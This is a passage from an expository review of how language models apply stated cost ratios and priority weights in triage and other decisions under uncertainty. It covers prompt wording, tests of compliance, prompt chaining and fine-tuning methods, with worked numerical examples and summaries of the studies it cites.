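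The objection seems weaker for an unconscious patient. He can't exercise his autonomy at that moment, and the alternative to a prediction is a relative's guess, which is wrong about a third of the time. Many patients might prefer the more accurate guess, and they could say so in advance. But the objection is hard to answer when someone is awake and talking to a triage service, because the prediction would replace a choice he could make himself. In that case, population data should set only the default that applies until he says otherwise.

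### Letting people check the inference

Inferring the trade-off removes the need to ask people about it, and it avoids some of the distortions that asking introduces. Laidlaw and Russell point out that people may judge a trade-off differently in the abstract than when they experience it. But actual choices can also mislead. Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of people who believe that life is priceless but don't wear a seat belt.

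The greater difference is that a wrong answer to a question at least comes from the person who was asked. Suppose an advisor infers a 1:1 ratio for our patient, whose real ratio is 5:1. At $p = 0.3$ it tells him to stay at home, which raises his expected loss from 0.7 to 1.5 by his own priorities. He sees only the advice, so he can't tell whether the advisor thought an emergency unlikely or wrongly guessed that he wouldn't much mind missing one.

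The obvious remedy is to show the user the inferred priority and let them correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, people edited plain-language statements of their values, which shows that this is practical. The study is weaker evidence that people catch mistakes, and the investors in Takayanagi's study hardly noticed when their advisor had the wrong profile.

How much confirmation helps depends almost entirely on how many mistakes people catch. Suppose the inference is right for 80% of users, and that nobody changes a correct one:

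| Share of wrong inferences that users correct | Users who accept what they see | Users with the right priority afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% |
| One in ten | 98% | 82% |
| Half | 90% | 90% |
| All | 80% | 100% |

A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that the inferences are good. In this example, the rate is highest when users correct none of the wrong inferences. To measure what share of wrong inferences people correct, a developer can deliberately show volunteers some wrong priorities and count how many they correct, using practice cases where no one acts on the advice.

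How the advisor words its assumption probably affects whether patients correct it. Most people would find "I have assumed that one missed emergency is no worse for you than one wasted trip" much easier to reject than "Your cost ratio is 1:1", particularly if the advisor adds that it would otherwise send them in. The advisor should also say where the assumption came from, because patients will find it easier to overrule if they learn that it rests on their age or on one remark about a busy week.

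## Stating the priority in the prompt

Once a clinic has settled on a cost ratio, the easiest way to apply it is to write it into the prompt, the text given to a model before it answers. The clinic needs no access to the model's internals and can change the instruction in a minute. However, the model's decisions may not fit the instruction. In some experiments they fit closely, but in others they barely changed or changed in the wrong direction.

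### Three ways to word it

A clinic that wants missed emergencies to count five times as much as unnecessary trips could write any of these:

| Form | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Plain language | "Missing an emergency is much worse than sending someone in for nothing." |
| Ratio | "Treat one missed emergency as five times as bad as one unnecessary trip." |
| Threshold | "Send the patient in if the chance of an emergency is at least 1 in 6." |

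Most managers would probably write the first version, but "much worse" could mean 3:1 or 50:1, so the model still has to choose a ratio. The second version states the ratio and leaves the model to calculate the threshold. The third states the threshold itself, but readers who don't know the formula can't see the value judgement behind it.

Yamin and colleagues tested both numerical forms in their triage study. They describe the ratio prompt as ordinary language that a clinical service might use, but their template reads more like an exam question. It assigns a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, describes the model as trained in decision analysis, and instructs it to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. A manager who states the priority less precisely may get worse results.

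A prompt can also pair the cost ratio with a hint about which way to err. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts about diabetes risk that state the relative cost of the two errors, and one version adds a hint to err towards "high" or "low" when uncertain. The hint might help a model that can't use a ratio well. But a model that applies 5:1 correctly already leans towards "high", so a hint to err towards "high" could push it further than the clinic's ratio warrants.

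### Checking whether the model complied

To measure compliance, researchers compare the ratio they asked for with the one the model's decisions reveal. They estimate the revealed ratio in the same way as a default priority, except that the decision prompt now states a ratio. These invented figures show three patterns they might find:

| Ratio in the prompt | Faithful model | Damped model | Unresponsive model |
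|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | 1:10 | 1:4 | 6:1 |
| 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 | 6:1 |
| 5:1 | 5:1 | 2.6:1 | 6:1 |
| 100:1 | 100:1 | 16:1 | 7:1 |

At 5:1 the unresponsive model looks better than the damped one because its default is close to the requested ratio. A clinic that tested only the ratio it planned to use would pick the wrong model. It should also test ratios it would never use, including the reverse of the one it wants. Prompts with 10:1 and 1:10 contain the same numbers, and a model might react to the large cost regardless of which error it applies to. The diabetes study checks for this by testing whether the models' internal activity reflects the direction of the costs or only their size.

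An error in the ratio moves the threshold more at some points on the scale than at others. When the damped model turns 100:1 into 16:1, its threshold rises from 1% to 6%. When it turns 1:10 into 1:4, the threshold falls from 91% to 80%, a bigger change even though the error in the ratio looks smaller. The number of patients affected depends on how many have a risk between the original and shifted thresholds.

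The clinic could compensate for damping by exaggerating the ratio in its prompt. If it wrote 15:1, the damped model in the table would act on roughly 5:1. But the written ratio would no longer be the one the clinic wants, and the correction could fail as soon as the developer updated the model.

### How well the triage models followed

Yamin and colleagues asked each of their 18 model configurations to apply seven cost ratios. One ratio set equal costs for the two types of error, and the other six counted one error 5, 10 or 100 times as much as the other, in each direction. The models generally adjusted in the right direction, but the size of the adjustment depended on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering.

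| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Close to the request across most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Also close |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all reasoning levels | Right direction but damped, especially at extreme ratios |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | Little movement, and cautious whatever the prompt said |

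The threshold prompt gave similar results. The weaker models still failed when given the threshold, so they seem to have had trouble applying it to a patient, not just converting a ratio into a threshold. A clinic that turns reasoning off to save money or time may therefore lose control of the trade-off. Because these models stay cautious, the clinic would notice only if it wanted fewer referrals.

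GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, had the most striking result. With a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 in the prompt, the reported share of emergencies it correctly referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the wider case set, which counts borderline cases as emergencies, the share rose by roughly 30%, with marginally more unnecessary referrals.

The 50% figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not specify whether it means percentage points or which baseline it used. The passage appears to make a comparison with ChatGPT Health, which caught 48% of emergencies. A rise of 50 percentage points would bring that to 98%, while a proportional rise of 50% would bring it to only 72%. Some of the improvement could also come from differences between the systems, since ChatGPT Health is a finished product with hidden instructions and a four-letter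 answer scale, while the other is a bare model that answers yes or no. Comparing GPT-5-mini with and without the ratio would be a fairer measure of what the prompt adds. The narrower case set also has only two illnesses among its emergencies.

A model can follow the stated ratio and still give patients the wrong trade-off if its probabilities are inaccurate. If it halves every probability and then applies 5:1, the effective ratio is 2:1, and the prompt would have to specify 11:1 to achieve 5:1. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could work out the adjusted ratio from a modest sample of its own reviewed cases and put it in the prompt.

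### Less success with four diagnoses

The same group found much weaker steering in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, where older models could defer instead of making a diagnosis. The prompt listed a penalty for each error and one for deferring. Yamin and colleagues then scored how far each revealed ratio had moved from the model's default towards the target:

$$\text{progress} = 1-\frac{\log(\text{new ratio}/\text{target})}{\log(\text{default}/\text{target})}$$

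For a model with a default of 4:1 and a target of 16:1, the scores would be:

| Revealed ratio after the prompt | Progress | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | −0.5 | Wrong direction |
| 4:1 | 0 | No movement |
| 8:1 | 0.5 | Undershot |
| 16:1 | 1 | On target |
| 32:1 | 1.5 | Overshot |

The researchers counted anything from 0.8 to 1.2 as on target, which in this example means a ratio between about 12:1 and 21:1.

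The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning hit the target most often, but its ratios still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, they moved the wrong way in 25% of settings, and GPT-5 was the most likely to undershoot. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way, which is surprising for a reasoning model. Wrong moves were more common for the ratio of missed cases to false alarms than for the cost of deferring.

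The score can make small movements look serious. If the default is 4:1, the target is 5:1 and the model ends up at 3.5:1, its progress is −0.6, even though its threshold rose only from 20% to 22%. Some of the moves in the wrong direction may therefore have had little effect on patients.

The models were also inconsistent after prompting. Even the best-fitting ratios matched only 74% to 77% of their new decisions. The match was 85% for heart disease but 67% for fever in children, so a clinic can't assume that a prompt that works for one condition will work for another.

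Part of the drop in deferrals may have come from the sample answer that ended each prompt to show the format, rather than from the penalties. The sample answer in the default prompt was that the model could not decide, and in the prompt with penalties, that it could. Models sometimes copy a sample's content as well as its format.

Prompting worked much better in triage than in diagnosis, but the two studies differed in several ways. The triage models were newer and had two options rather than three. The triage prompt told the model to minimise expected cost, while the diagnosis prompt asked it to consider the penalties and then asked whether it could make a decision. Neither study tried the other's wording on its own models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. Until this is tested, it seems sensible to tell the model what to do with the costs rather than just list them.

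Stating the penalties can also change the probability a model reports. A model's answers to the same plain question about probability typically differed by 0.09 to 0.11 when the question was repeated. Adding the penalties to the question shifted Llama's answers by 0.22 and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.16, but GPT-5's with high reasoning by only 0.11. In three of the four models, the probabilities given with the penalties stated were also worse at capturing what the model's decisions revealed about the diagnosis. A service that needs both a probability and a decision should therefore ask for the probability first, in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the penalties.

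### Predicting the benefit of a prompt

Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's default priority could predict how much a cost prompt would help, which a hospital might want to know before writing one. They first simulated a perfectly consistent decision-maker with the model's probabilities and default ratios, and added up the penalties for its mistakes using the true diagnoses and the target costs. They then replaced the default ratios with the target ratios and calculated how much the total fell. They compared this predicted gain with the gain the real model achieved after the prompt.

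The correlation was 0.56, so a model whose default is far from the target does tend to gain more, but the forecast is rough. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers replaced the target ratios with the ratios the models actually adopted after the prompt. This suggests that the forecast was inaccurate mostly because models adopted the wrong ratio, and much less because their decisions were erratic. However, the researchers fitted the adopted ratios to the same decisions whose results they were trying to explain, so the high correlation is partly built in and is not a forecast.

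They ran the same check on a prompt that left out the costs and supplied a reference probability of illness, estimated mainly from patient data. If this prompt had changed only the models' beliefs, the simulation with better probabilities and the old ratios should have predicted the gains. Instead, predicted and actual gains were weakly negatively correlated (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 once the simulation also used the models' revealed ratios with the probability in the prompt. This fits the earlier finding that a probability in the prompt changes a model's effective priorities as well as its information.

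Hospitals often have a separate risk score that they could add to a language model's prompt. If they do, they need to measure the model's cost ratio again.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A related way to state a priority is to tell the model how many points it gains for a correct answer and loses for a wrong one, with zero for declining to answer. If a correct answer gains $G$ points and a wrong one loses $L$, then answering with confidence $p$ is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average. This is above zero only when

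$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses eight, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 8/9, or about 89%. If a correct answer earns eight points and a wrong one loses one, it should answer whenever its confidence is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even a random guess on a question with four options exceeds that threshold, since it has a 25% chance of being right.

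Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, stated such scores in prompts to six models from 2024, two each from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. The questions came from medical licensing exams, a general knowledge test and graduate-level science problems. Stating the scores usually helped a little when the penalty for a wrong answer was large, but did not help when it was small.

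The models failed most clearly when a correct answer scored zero and a wrong one scored minus one. Answering can never raise the score under this rule, so a model should refuse every time. On the science questions, the models refused in only 6% to 42% of cases. They also refused some questions when a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one had no penalty.

The models could handle the arithmetic on its own. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a pure gamble on four boxes, refusals under the zero-or-minus-one rule rose to between 93% and 99%. So the trouble came from having to answer a question, judge their own confidence and weigh the points all at once. In one case, a model that was 95% confident and faced an eight-point penalty concluded that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, although answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40, or 0.55 points on average.

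### Giving each step its own prompt

Wu and colleagues' remedy was *prompt chaining*, which splits the work into separate requests. The first asks the question, the second asks how likely the answer is to be correct, and the third gives the scores and asks whether to answer. They compared this with a single prompt that listed the same three steps. These are the average scores of the six models on the medical exam, where 1 means that every answer was correct:

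| Prompt | +1 / −8 | +1 / −4 | +4 / −1 | +8 / −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores not mentioned | −0.619 | 0.100 | 0.774 | 0.797 |
| Scores stated | −0.573 | 0.123 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.600 | 0.075 | 0.773 | 0.795 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.162 | 0.224 | 0.741 | 0.762 |

Chaining helped a great deal in the two high-risk columns, and the models were much more likely to calculate an expected value when the decision had its own prompt. Merely listing the steps made little difference. But with a penalty of eight points, the average model scored below zero even with chaining, which is worse than it would have done by refusing every question. GPT-4o, the best of the six, scored 0.475.

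In the low-risk columns, chaining lowered scores slightly because it led models to refuse questions they should have answered. The loss was negligible for GPT-4o but much larger for GPT-4o-mini, whose score at +4/−1 fell from 0.747 to 0.659. The paper's advice for low-risk settings is to remove the option to refuse. This works for exams, but a triage service usually can't remove an option, because it must be able to either send a patient in or keep him at home.

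In the second step, the model judged its confidence more accurately when given only the letter it had chosen than when also given the reasoning behind the choice. Leaving out the reasoning improved the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. A persuasive explanation apparently makes a model too confident in its own answer.

Two reasoning models from early 2025 had the same difficulty. On the science questions at +1/−8, stating the scores changed o3-mini's result from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. With chaining, they reached −0.52 and −0.23. The triage study suggests that newer reasoning models need less help of this kind, at least for a yes-or-no question with two penalties.

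More recently, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested how models respond to a stated confidence threshold. Models answered 1,000 four-option questions and could choose a fifth option, asking a more capable model for help, when their confidence was below the threshold. A prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which asked for help less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80% and only 34.4% of the time above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma asked for help more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the most effective one for their experiment.

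A developer who tried only the first prompt would have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow a threshold. But choosing the best of 20 wordings is also risky, because a prompt that makes a model ask for help very often at 100% may also make it ask too often at 50%. A model that declines a third of all questions whether the threshold is 50% or 90% is cautious but is ignoring the instruction, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws in its title.

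That study also separates the skills by giving the model a candidate answer and the probability that it is correct, stating the rule, and asking whether to answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 60% and the threshold is 75%, the model should abstain, and it can work this out without knowing the subject.

The study's prompts also express the same threshold in different ways. In one, a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero. In another, "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer scores zero. Both imply a threshold of 75%, so a model that treats them differently is responding to how the threshold is presented.

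Even experts can get the numbers wrong. The original version of the first prompt, in a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, stated a threshold of 75% but a penalty of two points, which implies a threshold of 67%. If a prompt gives both a threshold and a penalty, its writer should check that they agree, because a model can't follow both if they conflict.

### Ranking values instead of pricing errors

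Many organisations would rather write a ranking, such as "put patient safety first, then the patient's wishes, then cost", than a number. Developers usually put such rankings in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. A ranking can cover conflicts that nobody has quantified, such as whether to tell a worried patient an unwelcome truth.

A ranking is either too extreme or too vague for a decision under uncertainty. If safety always comes before cost, even a one-in-a-million risk justifies a trip to the emergency department, so the service should send everyone. If the model applies the ranking less strictly, it has to decide for itself how much cost outweighs a small gain in safety.

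Evidence is mixed on whether models follow such instructions. Telling models which goal to put first worked in Murthy and colleagues' test of kind and informative wording. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences models state with those revealed by their choices. On the AIRiskDilemmas set, putting the stated preferences into the system prompt did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to them.

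This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that giving a model a list of values will be enough. However, Mahajan and colleagues also found that the match between stated and revealed preferences depended heavily on how they asked. When they let models abstain, the models were so often neutral that the correlation fell to about zero or below. A low correlation may therefore partly reflect the question format and weak or absent preferences, as well as a failure to follow instructions.

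### Wording and language

Even small changes to a prompt can move a trade-off that the prompt doesn't mention. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to act as a user's assistant and decide whether the user should accept money for some inconvenience, such as waiting an extra hour for an appointment. They varied the payment and estimated the amount at which each model would accept half the time. These are the prices in euros for an hour's wait:

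| Version of the prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in English | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.82 | 5.32 | 7.95 | 11.09 |
| Written in the first person | 1.19 | 0.92 | 4.41 | 2.49 | 2.93 | 6.74 |
| Reasoning before the answer | under 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 3.23 | 0.55 | 10.50 |
| French | 0.37 | 6.14 | 3.95 | 7.40 | 90.32 | 16.34 |
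| Dutch | 0.52 | 1.72 | 2.59 | 10.88 | over 1,000 | 29.99 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | over 1,000 | 4.26 | 4.76 | over 1,000 | 5.94 |

Having the user speak for himself made Gemini's price six times as high and cut GPT-4o's by more than half. Llama's price hardly changed between the English versions, but it was about six times as high in French and above €1,000 in Chinese. Local living costs don't explain the pattern. Mentioning the user's gender also shifted most models' prices, usually by about the same amount for men and women, so adding the detail seemed to matter more than which gender it was. In one case, found by accident, a single added or missing space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no.

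These models are older, and newer ones may be more consistent. The prompts also never stated how much the user minded waiting, so the experiment shows how wording affects default priorities. Stating how much the user minds waiting might make the answers more stable. The study did not test that, but its results are a reason to check. The two studies also differ in that the triage vignettes are in the first person and the diagnosis prompts are in the third. A hospital whose patients write in several languages should measure the revealed ratio in each language, even if its instruction is always in English.

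### When a prompt fails silently

A patient or regulator can read a priority stated in the prompt, and object to it, without knowing anything about machine learning. A service can also use 5:1 for one caller and 20:1 for the next, within the range the hospital allows, without maintaining two models. The triage results suggest that stating the priority in the prompt will often be good enough for a strong model that reasons before it answers, if the clinic can tolerate some imprecision.

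The main danger is that the model can fail to follow the stated priority without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital asks for 20:1, but the model keeps acting on its default of 4:1. It should send in everyone with a risk of about 5% or more, but it sends in only those at 20% or more. Our patient with a 30% risk goes to hospital either way, and so does anyone with obvious signs of a stroke, so spot checks on clear emergencies would find nothing wrong. The log would also contain the correct instruction in every conversation. But if 100 of the service's 1,000 daily callers have a risk between 5% and 20%, with an average of 12%, the model tells all 100 to stay at home, and about 12 of them have an emergency.

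To check whether the model applies the ratio, the hospital can run a fixed set of borderline practice cases at several ratios before launch, and again whenever the model, its reasoning level, the answer format or the wording of the prompt changes. If the referrals hardly change between 1:5 and 20:1, the model isn't using the instruction, even if its individual answers look sensible. This is a better safeguard than asking the model whether it applied the ratio, which is unlikely to help because models describe their own trade-offs poorly.

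## Training the model to apply stated priorities

If a model ignores the ratio in its prompt, a developer can try fine-tuning it on chosen examples so that it uses the ratio. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's *parameters*, the billions of internal numbers that determine its answers, until the answers are closer to the examples.

Improving a model's general accuracy is not a substitute for training it to apply stated priorities. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested 20 models on questions where some mistakes were much worse than others, and models with similar accuracy scored quite differently. GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer helped its score when mistakes were minor but hurt it when they were serious.

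### A fixed trade-off or a general skill

Developers can train a model to always treat a missed emergency as five times as bad as an unnecessary trip, or to apply whatever ratio the prompt states. Only the second kind of model takes the user's priorities as an input. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) writes the probability that such a model gives the answer $y$ as $\pi(y \mid x, w)$, where $x$ is the question and $w$ the user's priorities.

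| Situation | 5:1 trained in | Skill trained, ratio in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt omits the ratio | Still acts on 5:1 | Needs a default, or has to ask |
| The hospital moves to 3:1 | Needs retraining | Needs one new line of text |
| Patients want different ratios | Needs one model per ratio | One model serves everybody |
| A regulator wants to know the ratio | Has to measure it from decisions | Can read it, then test whether it works |

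Most language models already contain fixed trade-offs. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training on human ratings commits a model to one average preference that the developer chose. The model can't naturally adapt when a user cares more about, say, safety than creativity.

A fixed trade-off can also destroy information. *From Prediction to Decision* (2026) fine-tunes a model of bank transactions to maximise the bank's payoff under a fixed set of costs. Write $p$ for the probability that a payment is fraudulent and $a$ for the probability that the model blocks it. The expected cost is then

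$$a\,(1-p)\,C_{FP} + (1-a)\,p\,C_{FN}$$

This is a straight line in $a$, so the cost is always lowest at $a = 0$ or $a = 1$. At 5:1, training on cost alone pushes the model towards 1 for payments with a 20% chance of fraud and for those with a 90% chance. If the bank later decides that the two errors are equally bad, it should release the 20% payment and still block the 90% payment, but the model now gives both the same score.

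The paper's remedy is to penalize the model for moving far from the probabilities it gave before fine-tuning. This keeps the scores usable but makes them a compromise between an estimate of fraud and a decision about it. A bank that expects its costs to change would do better to keep a copy of the original probabilities.

### Teaching a model to act on its own probabilities

In their study of coherent decision-making, Yamin and colleagues tested whether small models can learn the general skill of applying stated priorities. Some organisations can't use a large model because patient records must stay on their premises or because each answer must be cheap and fast.

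The researchers took ten records from each of 20 public datasets and wrote them out as short descriptions. The events included loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures, spam and wildfires. For each of the 200 cases, they asked the model five times how likely the event was, without mentioning any action or cost, and averaged the answers to get the model's *reference belief*. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence with a decision to make, and asked for a probability and an action together.

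They used five cost ratios, 10:1, 5:1, 1:1, 1:5 and 1:10, and described each in eight ways. The eight wordings fall into four types, shown here for a ratio of 5:1:

| Type | Wordings | Example for a machine that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Intervention, insurance | Pay 100 for cover that pays out 600 if it fails |
| Hedge | Bet, traded contract | Stake 100 to win 500 if it fails |
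| Sure or uncertain payment | Flat fee or contingency, cash out or hold out | Take 100 now, or 600 only if it fails |
| Abstract ratio | Relative losses, relative rewards | Missing a failure is five times as bad as acting for nothing |

All four examples have a decision threshold of 1/6, but the arithmetic a model needs to find it differs. In the insurance example, someone without cover loses 600 if the machine fails, while someone with cover has still paid 100. Going without therefore costs only 500 more, so the correct ratio is 500 to 100, not 600 to 100.

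The target answer for each training example combined the model's own reference belief with the action that the decision rule gives for that belief. Suppose a model puts a student's risk of dropping out at 0.12. At 10:1 the target is "0.12, intervene", and at 5:1 it is "0.12, hold". The target doesn't depend on whether the student dropped out.

Yamin and colleagues trained two versions of each model. The direct version gives only the probability and the action. The worked version reasons about the evidence and then calculates the value of each option. To make the training targets for the worked version, they reused the model's own earlier reasoning and added a calculation generated by code, so nobody had to write explanations by hand.

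The training used three sizes of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, labelled from 2 to 12 billion parameters. Every run left out five of the 20 subjects and two of the eight wordings, to test whether the models had learned to apply stated priorities or had just learned the examples. Half of the runs left out both wordings of one type, such as the bet and the contract, so that kind of payoff appeared only in the test. The other runs left out wordings from two different types, so the models had already trained on similar ones.

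### Measuring the two failures

The study measures shifted beliefs and misapplied costs separately. Its figure for belief distortion is the average gap over all $N$ cases:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|p'_i - p_{E,i}\right|$$

Here $p_{E,i}$ is the reference belief for case $i$, and $p'_i$ is the probability given in the same answer as the decision. The other measure is the share of actions that contradict $p'_i$.

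One of the study's cases is a 27-year-old student who passed none of his four courses in the first semester and none of his five in the second. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help before he drops out costs 1,000, so the ratio is 10:1. Suppose the model's reference belief is 0.90. These invented answers show how the measures work, with the costs reversed in the last two rows:

| Ratio | Threshold | Probability given with the decision | Action | Distortion | Contradicts its stated belief? |
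|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | Hold | 0 | Yes |
| 10:1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | Intervene | 0.20 | No |
| 1:10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | Intervene | 0.07 | No |
| 1:10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | Hold | 0 | No |

In the 0.70 row, the model's belief has shifted a lot, but its action is still right. In the 0.97 row, a small shift in belief makes the action wrong by the model's original estimate. The action fits the new estimate, so a developer who counted only contradictions would miss the mistake.

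Some distortion is just random variation, because a model gives slightly different answers to the same question. If $\sigma_C$ is the spread of its probabilities when it decides and $\sigma_A$ the spread when it only estimates, a model whose belief never moved would still have an average distortion of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

The 5 appears because the reference belief averages five answers. With both spreads at 0.10, the noise is about 0.09. Yamin and colleagues remove it by squaring the measured distortion, subtracting the square of the noise, and taking the square root. A measured distortion of 0.20 would leave an excess of 0.18.

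### How well the training worked

The table gives the share of decisions that contradicted the probability in the same answer:

| Models and form of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All six, direct | 25–50% | Lower in every comparison, but 16–43% on a new type of payoff |
| Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B, worked | 5–8% | Under 2% on familiar wordings |
| The three others, worked | 15–50% | Several times lower |

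Before training, larger models did hardly better than smaller ones when they answered directly. The training carried over well to new subjects, so a model that learned the rule on loans and spam could apply it to heart disease. For five of the six models, the error rate on new subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower.

The models had more trouble with new descriptions of the payoffs. When answering directly, every model made more mistakes after training on only a similar wording, and still more when the whole type of description was new. When showing their working, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse on a new type than they had before training, with only a prompt to reason step by step. They seem to have learned calculations that suit particular payoffs and lost some of their ability to work out others.

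Beliefs followed the opposite pattern. Before training, mentioning the costs shifted the models' direct probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than noise could explain. Training the models to answer directly cut this excess shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. New wordings increased it by at most 0.02, but new subjects doubled or tripled it. Worked training also made the beliefs of four models steadier, while Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B were already about as steady when they reasoned without this training.

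A clinic can choose one wording and train the model on it, so the model's good transfer to new subjects matters more than its trouble with bets and contracts. If the clinic later replaces costs with points or rewards, it should test the model again.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the tests varied the subjects and wordings but used the same five ratios as the training. A model could do well by learning five thresholds, so the results don't show what it would do at 3:1 or 50:1. In the triage study, some models were least responsive at extreme ratios, so a developer should leave a few ratios out of training and test the model on those.

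The benefit of worked training over a good prompt also shrank as the models got bigger. The stronger triage models followed a stated ratio closely without extra training, so this kind of training looks most useful for a small model on a hospital's own computer.

### Coherent advice from wrong probabilities

Yamin and colleagues say that the study's two error measures test coherence rather than accuracy. A model could report a probability of 0.5 for every patient, apply every ratio perfectly and have zero error on both. The researchers used the true outcomes to build and check the cases but never as training targets, so nothing in the training made the probabilities more accurate.

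Training for coherence can make the advice worse. The model described earlier halves every probability it reports but still refers exactly the patients whose true risk is above 1/6. Its referrals are right for a 5:1 ratio, although they are inconsistent with the probabilities it reports. If a developer trains it to act on those probabilities, it will refer only patients whose reported risk is at least 1/6, which means a true risk of at least 1/3. Our patient, whose true risk is 0.3, would have been referred before this training. Afterward, the model advises him to stay at home, which is consistent with his reported risk of 0.15 but wrong for a 5:1 ratio.

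A hospital needs to compare the model's probabilities with its own patients' outcomes, preferably before training. If the probabilities are badly off, training the model to act on them is a mistake.

Using the model's own beliefs as training targets still makes sense for an experiment. If the researchers had trained the model on true outcomes, its decisions could have improved because it estimated better or because it applied the stated priorities better, and the researchers couldn't have told which from the final answers.

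### Training on stated weights

Other research trains models to balance qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The user states a weight for each quality, for example 80% for harmlessness and 20% for helpfulness. *Reward models*, programs each trained to rate one quality, score the answers.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to apply stated priorities using little compute. They scored existing answers with reward models, added each answer's scores to its prompt, and trained the model to produce the answer from the question and scores. A user could then request, for example, a very harmless but only moderately helpful answer by putting those scores in the prompt. Because the original data contained few high-scoring answers, the researchers also had the model generate new ones and trained it on the best of them.

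The method first converts the user's weights into target scores. When there are two qualities, any quality with a weight of at least 50% gets the highest score as its target, while a weight of 20% becomes a target 40% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. This worked better than using the weights directly, but the model receives different numbers from the ones the user stated.

He and colleagues put the weights themselves in the prompt. Their training rewards high scores and penalises the model when the balance of its scores strays too far from the requested balance. They measured whether a higher weight on one quality always shifted the balance of scores towards it. The rank correlation was 1.00 for both pairs of qualities, compared with 0.78 and 0.91 for Rewards-in-Context. The model also handled new weights, although these lay between ones used in training.

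A perfect rank correlation doesn't show that the model shifted by the right amount. A model that turned a request for 90% humour into 60%, and a request for 10% into 40%, would still score 1.00 if it kept the order. Some triage models showed this kind of damping. Severe damping is less likely in He and colleagues' model, because its answers were more spread out than those from Rewards-in-Context, but a hospital would need to check how far the model shifts as well as in which direction.

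Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that training on mostly balanced preference weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness, which needed more training near the extremes. Their method therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights that the model currently handles worst. The same approach could help with cost ratios, since nobody knows in advance which ones a model will handle badly.

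They also tested whether the model had learned to follow weights in general. After training it on one pair of qualities, they tested it on another pair by changing only the prompt. Its answers covered a range four to five times as wide as those of the untrained model, which barely responded to the same prompts. This is good evidence of a general skill, but the untrained model was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and newer models may respond much better to a prompt alone.

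These experiments are only indirectly relevant to a triage service. Weights of 80% and 20% don't mean that one kind of error is four times as bad as another, because they multiply scores whose scales are arbitrary. None of the tests required a model to act on an uncertain fact. A model can also be "harmless" by refusing to answer, which wouldn't protect a patient from a missed emergency. Asked which animals to hunt for fun, Lee and colleagues' model named deer and ducks when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness.

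Some methods leave the main model unchanged. In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) train a small model for each quality, then combine these models according to the user's weights to adjust the main model's choice of words. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lets people express a priority through examples. Its reward model shifts smoothly between favouring answers and favouring refusals as the mix of examples changes. A hospital with reviewed past cases but no agreed ratio might find examples easier to supply, though a reward model scores answers rather than giving advice.

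### Learning from a few thousand human choices

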